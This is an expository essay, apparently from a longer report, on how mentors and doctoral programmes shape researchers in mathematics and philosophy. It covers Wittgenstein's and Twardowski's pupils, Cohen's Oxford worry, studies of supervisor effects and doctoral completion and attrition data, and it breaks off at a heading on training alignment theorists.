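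Wittgenstein sometimes wanted to be challenged. In 1939 Alan Turing attended his lectures on the foundations of mathematics and argued that an engineer who relied on a system containing a contradiction might build a bridge that fell down. Wittgenstein thought people could avoid drawing conclusions from the contradiction. When Turing was going to miss a class, Wittgenstein told the others that it was no good getting them to agree to something Turing would reject. But Turing was not a typical student, since he was already a fellow of another college and had published a famous paper.

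Alice Ambrose, one of the pupils who had taken down Wittgenstein's dictation, published an article in 1935 that drew on his views about mathematics. He thought it misrepresented him and tried to stop its publication. When she went ahead, he broke with her. They were disputing what he believed rather than whether it was true, but a student who can't safely describe a teacher's views will also find it hard to criticize them.

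Wittgenstein urged several pupils to give up academic philosophy. Francis Skinner, a gifted mathematician, became a factory mechanic, and Maurice Drury became a doctor. After Wittgenstein died in 1951, von Wright, Elizabeth Anscombe and Rush Rhees published his manuscripts, and his influence grew enormously. Anscombe shows that a devoted pupil could become an original philosopher. She translated his main work, *Philosophical Investigations*, and her own book *Intention*, which owes a lot to him, founded the modern philosophy of action, a subject he had barely started.

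### Who could disagree and stay

Twardowski's students seem to have disagreed most freely with their teacher. Hilbert's students could disagree with him if they had a job elsewhere or another professor to turn to. Luzin welcomed corrections to a proof but took it badly when students lost interest in his problems. Wittgenstein's pupils risked a break with him if they disagreed.

Part of the explanation is that mathematicians can settle some disagreements by proof. Luzin could check Suslin's proof in an afternoon without giving up any authority, while Ambrose had nothing comparable to show Wittgenstein. This can't be the whole explanation, because Twardowski also taught philosophy. His students weren't unusually independent of him either, since the country had few chairs and his opinion counted when universities filled them. But he asked them to share a way of writing and arguing, so a student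 who rejected his view of truth in a clear, careful paper was still doing what he had taught. Wittgenstein's method was much harder to separate from his conclusions.

Memoirs are poor evidence of how tolerant a teacher was. Most come from students who stayed or did well, and people who gave up after a quarrel seldom write about it. Twardowski's pupils also controlled much of Polish philosophy for decades, so they had good reason to remember him as tolerant.

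### Collins's chains of philosophers

Two of these four schools are in philosophy, and both fit a pattern that the sociologist Randall Collins described in *The Sociology of Philosophies* (1998). Brentano taught Twardowski, who taught Leśniewski, who taught Tarski. Bertrand Russell taught Wittgenstein, who taught Anscombe. Collins charted who taught and argued with whom in ancient Greece, China, India, the Islamic world and Europe. He found that the most eminent philosophers had more links to other eminent philosophers than minor figures did, and that they usually had important rivals at the same time. He thought only about three to six positions could hold people's attention in any period, so newcomers had to know which were already taken. A teacher at the centre of the debate could show them this and give them the confidence to join in.

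Collins measured eminence mainly by how much space philosophers receive in later histories. One objection is that the historians who write them belong to the same networks as the philosophers. They learned whom to take seriously from their own teachers, who had learned it from theirs, so a well-connected philosopher may get more pages than an equally good one with no pupils. Historians also look harder for the connections of famous philosophers. If every philosopher in some period had five notable teachers or friends, and historians have found 80% of these links for the famous and 20% for the obscure, their charts will show four links for each famous philosopher and one for each obscure one, even though all had the same number.

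Collins could answer the first part of the objection by saying that he set out to explain influence, not merit. He defines a great philosopher as one whom later generations go on discussing. That makes his theory consistent, but we can't use his charts to judge whether a famous teacher makes a student's philosophy any better. Even if the charts are accurate, some of the chains would exist had the teachers taught their students nothing, because famous teachers attract ambitious and talented students.

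### Cohen's Oxford education

Students trained in one place may also share beliefs that they would have rejected had they trained elsewhere. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen had this worry about himself. In his lecture *Paradoxes of Conviction*, he compares his strongly political upbringing to a religious one because it instils intense belief in things that most other people think obviously false. He then noticed something similar about his philosophical training.

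In 1961 Cohen had chosen Oxford over Harvard for his graduate work. Philosophers at the two universities disagreed about whether there is a real distinction between analytic and synthetic sentences. Analytic sentences are supposed to be true purely because of what their words mean, while the truth of synthetic ones also depends on how the world is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) gives "Pediatricians are doctors" as an example of an analytic sentence and "Pediatricians are rich" as an example of a synthetic one. At Harvard, W. V. Quine had argued that nobody could explain the distinction without notions, such as sameness of meaning, that were just as unclear. At Oxford, Paul Grice and Peter Strawson had replied that people largely agree on how to sort new sentences into the two groups, which would be strange if there were no difference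 between them.

Cohen realised that people of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction and those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. His reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. He accepted the distinction at least partly because he had studied at Oxford.
2. At Harvard he would have met the same arguments and probably rejected it.
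3. The fact that he studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is real.
4. So unless he has better grounds than a Harvard graduate has, it is irrational for him to go on believing in it.

A reviewer in New Left Review found the charge of irrationality strained, since few people would call their beliefs irrational just because a case they haven't heard might be equally strong. This is a good defense of someone who has heard only one side, but it doesn't help Cohen, who had heard Quine's case and still thought that his own verdict on it depended on where he had lived.

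Premise 2 is easier to doubt. Students choose where to study, and those who already liked careful analysis of ordinary words had a reason to prefer Oxford. If Cohen was one of them, he might have resisted Quine at Harvard too. The difference between the two groups of graduates doesn't show how much either university changed its students' minds.

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, separates what causes a belief from what justifies it. He believes that his friend Tom has a baby boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, and this memory is both a cause of his belief and a good ground for it. Other causes, such as where someone went to university, aren't grounds at all. But White argues that learning about such a cause doesn't by itself undermine a belief. It gives someone a reason for doubt only by revealing something else, such as that they never had good evidence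 or that equally capable people disagree with them.

A simple case supports him. Suppose a student tosses a coin to choose between two lectures, and the one she attends includes a proof that there are infinitely many primes. If the coin had landed the other way, she would have no opinion about the theorem. The toss is no reason to believe it, but she needn't doubt it, because the proof she saw by luck is still good evidence.

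Suppose that she tosses a coin to choose between two guidebooks, and later learns that they give opposite accounts of which mushrooms are safe. If she has no idea which author is more reliable, she should stop trusting her book, at least until she finds out more. White can explain this too, since the conflict between the books would give her reason for doubt even if she had chosen hers carefully. Cohen's situation falls between these two cases. He had arguments, as the student with the proof did, but he also knew that capable people had weighed the same arguments and reached the opposite conclusion.

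White seems right that the disagreement itself is the main reason for doubt. Cohen would have had nearly as much reason to doubt the distinction if Harvard and Oxford graduates had been split on it at random. But the origin of a belief can still matter, because it affects how much support one should draw from people who agree. If a philosopher with no opinion on a question learns that ten colleagues all accept the same answer, and each of them is right 60% of the time and decided independently, the odds are about 58 to 1 that the answer is correct. If all ten simply took it from one teacher who is right 60% of the time, the odds are only 3 to 2. Cohen's Oxford colleagues were not that credulous, but they were not independent either, so their agreement with Strawson's argument was weaker evidence than it must have seemed.

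Cohen's worry is weak when applied to a finished proof. A graduate of any department who looks at the two segments in Suslin's case will see that Lebesgue's step fails. The worry is much stronger when applied to the choice of problems, even in mathematics. R. L. Moore's students who wrote about spirals would probably have worked on something else at Göttingen, and they could not have used any theorem about spirals to judge whether that would have been better.

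## Whether mentors change their students' careers

Histories of research schools are mostly about famous teachers, so they can't show how much difference an ordinary supervisor makes. To measure that, researchers need records of thousands of supervisors and their students' careers, which mathematicians have kept unusually well.

### The Mathematics Genealogy Project and the problem of selection

The Mathematics Genealogy Project is an online database that lists each mathematician's doctoral year, supervisor and any doctoral students, so people can trace their academic ancestors back for centuries. In November 2007 it covered 114,666 mathematicians, the earliest from 1637. The information is self-reported and incomplete, with no recorded supervisor for more than 16,000 of the mathematicians.

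Records like these show that successful supervisors tend to have successful students, but selection could explain this. Suppose that, of 20 doctoral students, ten have a 60% chance of becoming professors and ten have a 20% chance, whoever supervises them. A famous supervisor takes eight of the stronger students and two of the weaker ones, and a colleague takes the rest. On average, 5.2 of the famous supervisor's students become professors, compared with 2.8 of the colleague's.

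Students and supervisors choose each other. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman interviewed American Nobel laureates, and according to *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships*, most of them had been quite selective about their supervisors. Many had worked under another laureate, generally before either of them won the prize. Assigning students to supervisors at random would remove this selection, but it might harm the students' careers, so researchers have had to look for substitutes.

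### Counting students' students

*The role of mentorship on protégé performance* (Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral, 2010) used the Mathematics Genealogy Project to study fecundity, the number of doctoral students a person goes on to supervise. It focused on 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960, because earlier records are thin and later graduates might still have been supervising.

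They started with a simple model of how many students a mathematician has. After each student, the mathematician either takes on another, with a fixed probability, or stops for good. Some people have much more opportunity to supervise than others, so the model has two groups, "haves" and "have-nots". The probability that a mathematician has exactly *k* students is then

*p*(*k*) = *π* e^(−*k*/*κ*₁) (1 − e^(−1/*κ*₁)) + (1 − *π*) e^(−*k*/*κ*₂) (1 − e^(−1/*κ*₂))

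Here *π* is the share of haves, *κ*₁ is the average fecundity of the haves and *κ*₂ that of the have-nots. Malmgren and colleagues estimated the averages at 9.8 and 0.47, though the formula's exact means are lower, about 9.3 and 0.14. With these values, after each student, a have goes on to another about 90% of the time and a have-not about 12% of the time. Haves are about six times as likely as have-nots to have exactly two students, so the researchers classed anyone with two or more as a have. The two averages stayed stable for 60 years, while the share of haves rose and fell with wars and research funding.

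The model doesn't show whether supervisors affect their students. To test this, Malmgren and colleagues used a computer to shuffle the genealogy, swapping students who had graduated in the same year between supervisors. Each supervisor kept the same number of students, with the same graduation years, and each student kept the same number of later students. They made 1,000 shuffled genealogies this way, then another 1,000 in which students could move only between supervisors who had themselves graduated in the same year. If supervisors' fecundity is unrelated to their students' fecundity, the real genealogy should resemble the shuffled ones.

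Suppose six mathematicians graduate in 1930 and later supervise 0, 1, 2, 4, 7 and 10 students, an average of 4. Two of them had supervisors with low fecundity. Over many shuffles, the mathematicians assigned to those supervisors will average 4 students, so that is the expected figure. If the real pair supervised 4 and 7 students, their average is 5.5, which is 37.5% more than expected. With only six people this would mean little, because a third of all possible pairs would average at least 5.5. Malmgren and colleagues studied thousands of people, and their main results would rarely arise by chance.

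They found that students of supervisors with fewer than three students went on to supervise 37% more students of their own than expected, regardless of when in the supervisor's career they graduated. When supervisors had ten or more students, those who graduated in the first third of the supervisor's career went on to supervise 29% more students than expected, and those who graduated in the last third supervised 31% fewer. If the expected number is 4, these percentages give about 5.5, 5.2 and 2.8 students.

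### Rival explanations

The 37% result is surprising because students who imitated a supervisor with few students would have few themselves. Malmgren and colleagues suggest that supervisors with few students may be more aware of what good supervision takes and give each student more. Alternatively, these supervisors may attract or select students with a talent for mentoring. Prolific supervisors may put less effort into each student as they get older, or they may attract ambitious students early in their careers and less ambitious ones later. Comparing the real genealogies with shuffled ones can't separate training from selection in either case.

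Malmgren and colleagues could identify prolific supervisors only in hindsight, and a supervisor may become prolific because their first few students do well and attract more. The first students of prolific supervisors would then look unusually successful even if all supervisors were equally good.

Gaps in the records could also produce some of the 37%, and shuffling can't correct for missing students. Suppose a supervisor trained five students, four of whom became schoolteachers and were never recorded. The fifth became a professor with ten students, one of whom entered the whole lineage into the database. The database would show one student for the supervisor and ten for the professor.

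Fecundity is also a limited measure of success. It correlates with other measures: members of the US National Academy of Sciences averaged 14 students, compared with 3.1 for other mathematicians, and people with more students tended to publish more. But supervising doctoral students requires a job at a university that awards doctorates. Kurt Gödel, one of the greatest logicians of the twentieth century, had no doctoral students and would count as a have-not. Fecundity also doesn't measure how good the students' mathematics was.

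### The dismissals of 1933

In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) studied professors who lost their posts for reasons unrelated to their students' ability. In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included most German professors. By the end of 1934 it had dismissed 41 of the country's 224 mathematics professors (18%), who accounted for 47% of recent publications, weighted by later citations. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematics professors and the University of Berlin lost 5 of 13, while Hamburg and several others lost none.

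Waldinger had biographical records of 690 students who earned mathematics doctorates in Germany between 1923 and 1938. He scored each professor by counting the citations that their articles from 1925 to 1932 eventually received and dividing by eight, the number of years. A department's quality is the average score of its professors. If three professors score 1, 2 and 3, the department's quality falls from 2 to 1.5 if the government dismisses the best of them, and rises to 2.5 if it dismisses the weakest. Several departments improved on this measure.

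Waldinger then compared how students' results changed in departments with and without dismissals. As a made-up example, suppose the share of students who publish their thesis in a leading journal falls from 40% to 22% in a department with dismissals, and from 20% to 15% in one without. The 5-point fall in the second department reflects whatever was happening across the country. The first department fell by 18 points, so the dismissals account for the other 13. Comparing changes removes the effect of lasting differences between departments, including the tendency of better departments to attract better students. Waldinger applied this method to 33 departments and adjusted for the number of students per professor.

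The table shows his estimates of what happens when faculty quality rises by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely it typically varies.

| Outcome | All students in the sample | Effect of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Published the thesis in a leading journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had work cited at least once | 30% | +16 percentage points |
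| Average lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These effects are large, and selection is a much less likely explanation for them than for Malmgren's results. The government dismissed professors for their ancestry or politics, and students who had chosen a department before 1933 had no reason to expect it to lose half its professors. Most of those dismissed soon emigrated, so they could hardly go on supervising unofficially. Leaving out Jewish students, who faced discrimination themselves, didn't change the results. Waldinger also told Inside Higher Ed that he had ruled out that students did worse merely because fewer professors remained to teach them.

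The method is valid only if students in the affected departments would have followed the same trend as students elsewhere without the dismissals. Waldinger reports that the trends were the same before 1933, which supports this but can't prove it. The evidence is strongest for students who were already committed to a department, because German students changed university about once on average, and those who started a thesis after 1933 could avoid a department that had lost its best people. If the strongest students did so, selection would account for some of the decline.

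Waldinger's estimates concern whole departments, so they combine the effect of good supervisors with that of good lectures and seminars, and perhaps of professors who edited journals or whose recommendations carried weight. Kikuchi (2017) came closer to isolating the supervisor's effect by using turnover among professors in a leading physics programme. A supervisor one standard deviation better increased the growth of a student's research achievement by 0.54 standard deviations, or 0.64 more first-author papers in top journals. Physics students often join their supervisors' projects, though, so the effect in mathematics could be quite different.

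The dismissals had a different effect on established researchers. *Peer Effects in Science* reports that the quality of a professor's department didn't affect the professor's productivity, but the quality of their co-authors mattered a great deal. Its explanation is that professors have contacts elsewhere, which doctoral students don't have yet. A student who loses a good supervisor may have nobody else to ask.

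### Students of future prizewinners

*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) uses matching to deal with selection, because its data include no large-scale dismissal of professors by a government. The study followed 37,157 supervisors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics between 1960 and 2017. Ma and colleagues grouped supervisors in the same field who had similar records, including publications, citations, number of students and university rank. One supervisor in each group later won a scientific prize, and they looked at that supervisor's students who had graduated before the prize. Supervisors with similar reputations should attract similar students, so any later difference between the students might come from the supervision.

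In the raw data, the students of future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely as the other students to win prizes and 4.4 times as likely to enter the National Academy of Sciences. After adjustment for factors such as the student's citations and co-authors, their odds were 2.1 times as high for a prize and 1.4 times as high for the Academy. Both groups got first jobs at universities of similar rank. The future prizewinners' students had fewer citations at first, 28 a year compared with 37, but overtook the others about ten years after graduating.

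The similar first jobs suggest that the matching worked fairly well, but Ma and colleagues could match supervisors only on what the records contain. Although they describe the future prizewinners' ability as hidden, students may have noticed it by sitting in on a course or asking around before choosing a supervisor. If the most perceptive students recognized and chose the exceptional professor among several similar ones, they might have done well with any of those professors. Prizewinners can also nominate their former students for prizes.

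Ma and colleagues also found that students were more successful when they worked on different topics from their supervisors and wrote a smaller share of their papers with them. They conclude that students do best when they break away. That may be good advice, but long careers could produce the same pattern. Suppose two students each write five papers with their supervisors. One leaves research after ten papers in total and the other writes a hundred. The joint papers make up 50% of the first student's work and 5% of the second's, even if both became independent at the same age.

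The finding about joint papers is also harder to apply to mathematics, where supervisors seldom put their names on thesis work. The main regressions combine all four fields, so they give no separate estimate for mathematicians.

### Large groups and young supervisors

Studies of people who stayed in research can miss students whom a successful supervisor let down. *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2022) therefore examines who dropped out in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. It counts scientists as survivors if they trained at least one mentee within 25 years, and compares the quarter from the largest groups in each year with the quarter from the smallest.

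In the 1990s the survival rate was 30% to 40% lower for students from large groups than for those from small groups. Survivors from large groups had more students and more citations than survivors from small groups. Students of supervisors who published a lot were also less likely to survive. Xing and colleagues think that busy supervisors have too little time for each student. In large groups, survivors had written more papers with their supervisor than dropouts, while in small groups there was no noticeable difference.

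This fits their explanation, but supervisors with limited time may also favor the students who already look most promising. If a large group loses all but its strongest members, the survivors will have impressive records even if the training was poor. A student choosing between groups should probably care more about the survival rate than about the survivors' records, since nobody knows in advance who will survive. Mathematics may differ here too, because its students don't need a laboratory.

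*Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (Hong, Liu and Ni, 2026) provides a modern comparison for Malmgren's findings about early and late students. It covers 250,838 people who earned American doctorates between 2006 and 2019, and classes supervisors as early-career if they were within ten years of their own doctorate and late-career if they were more than 20 years past it. In mathematics and computing, students of early-career supervisors had about 16% higher odds than students of late-career supervisors of getting a faculty job at an American university within five years. The difference was no longer significant after adjustment for students' publications during the doctorate.

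Older supervisors had advantages of their own. In mathematics and computing, their former students had 24% higher odds of later working with one of the supervisor's collaborators without the supervisor. Among students who found faculty jobs, those with mid-career supervisors were somewhat more likely than those with early-career supervisors to find one at a university ranked in the top 11–20%, though this result was barely statistically significant.

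The results on faculty jobs agree in direction with Malmgren's but confirm them only weakly. Malmgren and colleagues found a decline only among supervisors who eventually had ten or more students, and they counted students, not jobs. Hong and colleagues matched students on their earlier publications and their university's rank, but acknowledge that supervisors may differ in ways they couldn't observe. Xing and colleagues found that senior supervisors' students were slightly more likely to stay in academia in chemistry and neuroscience, and slightly less likely in physics, so age alone is a weak basis for choosing a supervisor.

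### Data on philosophers

None of these studies followed philosophers. Hong and colleagues left out the humanities because researchers there often publish books, which databases of papers miss. Philosophy's closest equivalent to the Mathematics Genealogy Project is the Academic Family Tree, a volunteer-built database that covers many subjects. *The academic Great Gatsby Curve* used 245,506 supervisor–student relationships from it, across 22 disciplines, which shows that such records can support large studies. Volunteers probably record famous philosophers and their students most fully, so gaps could distort the results, as they may have for mathematicians. Collins's charts of who taught whom have a similar weakness.

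The Academic Philosophy Data and Analysis project follows recent philosophy graduates into jobs, which helps people compare departments but does not solve the problem of selection. A historian could try to repeat Waldinger's study in philosophy, since the Nazis also dismissed philosophers, including Ernst Cassirer at Hamburg. That would require a register of philosophy students as complete as the one for mathematics and a better measure of quality than article citations.

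### Careers and research judgment

Waldinger's study makes it likely that strong departments improve their students' careers, at least in mathematics. The evidence about which kinds of supervisor help students most is much weaker, because able students may prefer some kinds to others. These researchers counted jobs, prizes, citations and students, which also depend on money, contacts and luck, and did not measure research judgment. Citation counts, for example, could favor someone with poor judgment in a fashionable field over someone with excellent judgment who spends ten years on an important problem and publishes little.

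*Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training* (2026), a study of bioscience, addresses the difficulty of explaining why some students who publish in the most highly cited journals continue to do so after graduating. They may still be drawing on their supervisor's resources, their early success may have opened doors, or they may have learned to do better research. Most of the study's measures of supervisors, students and their working environment correlated only weakly with later results, generally below 0.2. Such correlations can't show which of these explanations is correct.

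Ma and colleagues favour the explanation that future prizewinners pass on tacit knowledge, such as how to select a problem and frame a question, which students can apply to their own topics. This is close to what Polanyi described, and it would explain why students who change topics still do well. But Ma and colleagues inferred this knowledge from the prizes, and they call for research that measures it directly.

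Researchers could measure students' improvement with tests like the ones in earlier sections. They could give students short arguments with hidden flaws, like those Inglis and Alcock used, at the start and end of the doctorate. They could also show them questions whose answers are known but unpublished, and ask which ones a beginner could solve in a year. Comparing improvement under different supervisors would not solve the selection problem, but the tests would measure the relevant outcome.

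## Who finishes a doctorate in mathematics or philosophy, and how long it takes

Most studies of how supervisors affect careers include only people who finished their doctorates, so they leave out the many students who never do. In some philosophy programmes, about a third of students leave without the degree. Anyone who wants to copy doctoral training needs to know how much of its success comes from teaching students and how much comes from struggling students dropping out.

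### Measuring completion and attrition

A completion rate is the share of an entering cohort that has earned the degree after a stated number of years, and an attrition rate is the share that has left without it by then. The two may add up to less than 100%, because some students may still be enrolled.

The Council of Graduate Schools (CGS), an association of North American universities, began collecting figures on doctoral completion in the 2000s. Its president, Debra Stewart, wrote in the foreword to *Ph.D. Completion and Attrition* (Sowell, Zhang and colleagues, 2008) that the most urgent problem in American doctoral education was that too few admitted students graduated. Sowell's talk *Ph. D. Completion and Attrition* (2008) covered 12,135 students in many subjects who had started between 1992 and 1995. After seven years, 46% had finished, 28% had left and about a quarter were still working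 on the degree. After ten years, 57% had finished, 31% had left and 12% were still working on it.

A completion rate therefore means little unless one knows how long the students had. In the CGS data, about 29% of humanities students had finished after seven years and 49% after ten. When the National Research Council (NRC) compared American doctoral programmes, it counted only students who finished within eight years in the humanities or six in other subjects. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Completion Rates for Doctorate Programs in the Humanities* notes that the median humanities doctorate then took about ten years, so this rule missed many people who went on to graduate. On the NRC's measure, the middle half of humanities programmes had completion rates between just over 25% and 55%.

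The number of new doctorates doesn't measure the completion rate either. *New Data Shows Steep Decline in Humanities Ph.D.s in Last Decade* (Sanchez, 2026) reports that American students wrote 49% fewer humanities dissertations than in 2015, with philosophy among the subjects that declined. Departments may have admitted fewer students, or more students may have left before finishing, and the count doesn't show which.

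### Why median times leave out those who quit

The best current source on time to degree is the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Survey of Earned Doctorates*, an annual census of people who receive research doctorates from American universities. It measures time from the bachelor's degree, from entry to graduate school, and from entry to the doctoral programme. Suppose someone finishes a bachelor's degree in 2015, works for a year, takes a two-year master's degree at another university, starts a doctorate in 2018 and graduates in 2024. By these measures, the doctorate took nine, eight and six years. If the doctoral programme required the master's degree, the survey counts those two years as part of the doctorate, so the six years become eight.

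| Median years to a doctorate, 2024 graduates | Mathematics and statistics | All fields |
|---|---|---|
| From entering the doctoral programme | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| From entering graduate school | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| From the bachelor's degree | 7.0 | 8.6 |

These medians come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Median years to science and engineering research doctorate*, which has no separate figure for philosophy. A typical mathematics graduate takes a little over five years to finish, but the survey doesn't include students who quit.

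Leaving these people out can also make a department look worse when it improves. Suppose ten students enter, four leave, and the other six finish after 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7 years. The median is 5.5 years. If the department helps students who are close to giving up, and two of the four finish after eight years instead of leaving, the median rises to 6, although the other six finish no later than before.

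An alternative measure is the time it takes half of all entrants to finish, which is nearly ten years for the mathematicians in the CGS data.

### Mathematics

The CGS project found that 51% of mathematics students who entered between 1992 and 1995 had finished within ten years. That was below physics (59%) and chemistry (62%), above computer science (41%), and close to the humanities as a whole (49%). These students started more than 30 years ago, and the universities chose to take part, so the figure may not describe mathematics departments today.

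Completion rates also differed between groups. In mathematics and the physical sciences combined, 68% of international students finished within ten years, compared with 51% of domestic students. Men finished more often than women, 59% to 52%, and among American students, 52% of white students and 37% of African American students finished. International students may face tougher selection, and some would lose their right to stay in the country if they left the programme.

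Ma, Wood and colleagues (2018), in *Admission predictors for success in a mathematics graduate program*, cite the same CGS project for a national completion rate of 47.5% in mathematics. They don't say which students this covers, how long they had, or why it differs from 51%. They may have used a seven-year rate, since their own study gives students seven years. The CGS seven-year rate for mathematics and the physical sciences combined was about 48%. If that is the source, the two figures are compatible, but the lower one isn't specific to mathematics.

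The mathematics department at Rutgers University shows more clearly how definitions change a rate. Its report *Our Ph.D. graduation rate* states that 153 students entered between 1995 and 2005, and 100 (65%) had finished by late 2010. The NRC gave the department a six-year completion rate of only 36.8%, partly because it looked at the 73 students who entered between 1996 and 2000, a less successful group. Of these, 37 (51%) graduated by October of their sixth year. But Rutgers awards degrees in May and October, and the NRC's deadline excluded the October graduates, some of whom had finished the work months earlier. Without them the rate falls to 42%. The department couldn't explain the remaining gap.

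Small cohorts also make a department's completion rate unstable, so a single year's figure can be very misleading. The Rutgers Mathematics Department's *The PhD completion data of the Rutgers Math Ph.D. program* (2010) shows that 15 of the 16 students who entered in 1999 finished, but only 4 of the 12 who entered in 2000.

*A Study of PhD completion rates in the Mathematical Sciences*, an unofficial compilation from Villanova University, puts the completion rate at Rutgers at 83%. It divides the average number of doctorates a department awards each year by the average number of fully funded first-year students. This method doesn't track individual students, and it can be wrong when a department grows or when some funded students aren't aiming for a doctorate. The estimates for other mathematics departments range from 10% at the University of Toledo to 89% at Harvard. Even if many are off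 by 20 percentage points, completion rates must differ greatly between departments.

### Predicting who will finish

Ma, Wood and colleagues studied whether a department could predict from applications which students would earn the doctorate within seven years. Their sample was 203 students who entered one mathematics programme in southern California over nine years. About 55% of those admitted between 2005 and 2010 finished within seven years.

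Undergraduate grades did not predict success, and verbal GRE scores predicted it only weakly. In one model, ten extra points on the verbal section would raise a student's chance of success from 55% to about 67%. In a model that also included citizenship, grades and the quantitative score, the verbal score's effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The quantitative score did predict success in that model, although most students scored close to the maximum.

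The study suggests that once a department has chosen its students, their grades are little help in predicting which of them will finish. It doesn't show that admissions committees should ignore grades, because everyone in the study had already been admitted. A student admitted with mediocre grades probably had something else in their favor, such as a strong recommendation or a degree from a demanding university, and Ma, Wood and colleagues found that students from more highly ranked American universities tended to do better. Grades might predict success well among all 200 to 300 applicants in a typical year but not among the 15 to 25 who entered.

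### Philosophy

Nobody keeps comprehensive records of who leaves philosophy doctorates. The figures below come from *Doctoral Program Attrition*, a 2023 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, for which Martin Willard and Carolyn Dicey Jennings collected data that universities had published.

| Programme | Years of entry | Entrants | Left without the doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of public universities | 2006 | 97 | 36% |
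| Princeton | 2000–2009 | 94 | 23% |
| New York University | 2005–2014 | 65 | 20% |
| Yale | 2009–2016 | 46 | 17% |
| Michigan | 2006–2015 | 61 | 11% |

These programmes are hard to rank because they counted departures over different lengths of time. Yale counted departures up to October 2021, when its newest students had been there for only five years. Michigan's 11% is also only seven people, so three more departures would have made it 16%.

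About 185 students entered the University of California's eight philosophy programmes between 2006 and 2009. About half (49%) finished within eight years, and 62% within ten. Willard and Jennings estimate that about 30% left without finishing. The programmes were selective, since they later admitted about one applicant in ten. American law schools lose about 7% of their students, but law students can graduate by passing courses, whereas a doctorate also requires a thesis.

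A department's placement rate counts only graduates, so it overstates an entrant's chance of getting a permanent academic post, and the gap grows with attrition. The average philosophy programme that Willard and Jennings considered produced 40 graduates between 2012 and 2021, and about 38% of them, or 15 people, now have permanent academic posts. If attrition is 11%, those 40 graduates came from about 45 entrants, and an entrant's chance of a permanent post is roughly one in three. If attrition is 36%, they came from about 63 entrants, and the chance is about one in four.

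The example assumes that the two programmes place their graduates equally well. A programme that loses many of its weaker students might place those who remain at a higher rate than average. But to give its entrants the same chance of being placed as the programme with low attrition, it would have to place about 21 of its 40 graduates, or 53%.

Surveys can add to the problem. For *APDA 2021 Survey of Philosophy PhD Students and Recent Graduates*, Jennings and Dayer invited the people in the Academic Philosophy Data and Analysis project's jobs database, which Jennings also works on. Of those who replied, 59% had permanent academic posts, compared with 42% of those invited. Jennings and Dayer warn that this difference might make the discipline look better than it is. The survey did not include anyone who had left without a doctorate.

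### Why students leave

Willard and Jennings list many reasons for leaving, including illness, family, money, dislike of academic life and the fear of never finishing. Some students transfer to another university, and others decide that a master's degree is enough. An earlier survey by the project behind the jobs database found that philosophy graduates in non-academic jobs earned around $37,000 a year more than those in permanent academic posts, after adjusting for factors such as graduation year and specialism. Someone who leaves in the second year for a better-paid job may have made a good decision.

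Departments can also drive students out. The Villanova compilation attributes low completion in mathematics to heavy teaching loads, examinations that eliminate too many people, and poor supervision. For a 2002 study, Abbe Herzig interviewed students and professors in one American mathematics department. She argued that students need to take part in real mathematical activity to persist, and that the early years of courses and examinations gave them little chance to do so. Her account is plausible, but professors may also tend to involve students who already look likely to succeed, which would make involvement seem more important than it is.

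The timing of departures partly fits Herzig's argument. In the CGS data for all subjects, 20% of entrants had left by the end of the third year, almost two-thirds of all who left within ten years. If mathematics follows the same pattern, many students leave before they have had much time with a supervisor or a thesis problem. But most departments also hold their qualifying examinations in these years, so the students may have left because they failed or expected to fail.

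Lack of money matters more in some subjects than in others. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Vast Racial Differences in the Financing of Doctoral Education* (2026) reports that 38.5% of African Americans who earned doctorates in 2025 paid for them mainly from their own funds or savings, compared with about a fifth of white graduates. These figures combine all subjects and include only people who finished, so they can't show how many left because they ran out of money. Few doctoral students in mathematics have to pay their own way, because departments need so many teaching assistants.

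From 1991 the Andrew W. Mellon Foundation gave more than $80 million over ten years to about 50 departments in the humanities and related social sciences, at ten leading American universities, to redesign their programmes so that more students finished, and finished sooner. Ronald Ehrenberg, Jeffrey Groen and colleagues compared these departments with similar ones that received no money. They estimated that the grants reduced attrition and shortened the time to degree, but only modestly. They attributed part of the improvement to smaller entering classes, better financial support and stronger students. Because some of the improvement came from admitting stronger students, the programme helped students who would have entered anyway by less than even this modest estimate.

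### Training or filtering

A department can produce good researchers by training its students or by filtering out the weaker ones, and its graduates may look the same either way. Suppose two departments each enroll 100 students, 40 of whom would make good researchers without further training.

Suppose two departments each admit 100 students, 40 of them good. The first teaches them nothing useful but sets hard examinations. Fifty students leave, including only four of the good ones, so 36 of its 50 graduates are good. The second loses 50 students for reasons unrelated to ability, which leaves 20 good students and 30 weaker ones. It then trains 16 of the weaker ones to be good researchers, so 36 of its 50 graduates are good too.

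The difference affects what a department would gain by reducing attrition. If the department with the examinations kept everyone, it would graduate four more good researchers and 46 more weak ones. If the other department kept everyone and trained them equally well, it would graduate 36 more good researchers and 14 more weak ones.

Real departments both train students and select among them. A qualifying examination does both, since it makes students learn the material and removes those who can't. Many carefully chosen students leave, which suggests that departments can't identify future researchers from applications and have to watch them work to find out. That takes years, which short programmes for alignment theorists don't have. The examinations are also a doubtful test of research judgment, because they mainly measure whether a student has mastered known mathematics, and some of the people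 who fail might have had good judgment.

Filtering can't account for all of a department's success, because students already committed to a department did worse after the dismissals of 1933, and a change in admissions can't easily explain that. But Waldinger's study doesn't show how much of a normal department's success comes from training, and neither do completion rates. Testing students' judgment at the start and end of the doctorate would help answer that question only if researchers also tested the people who left.

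## How alignment theorists are trained today

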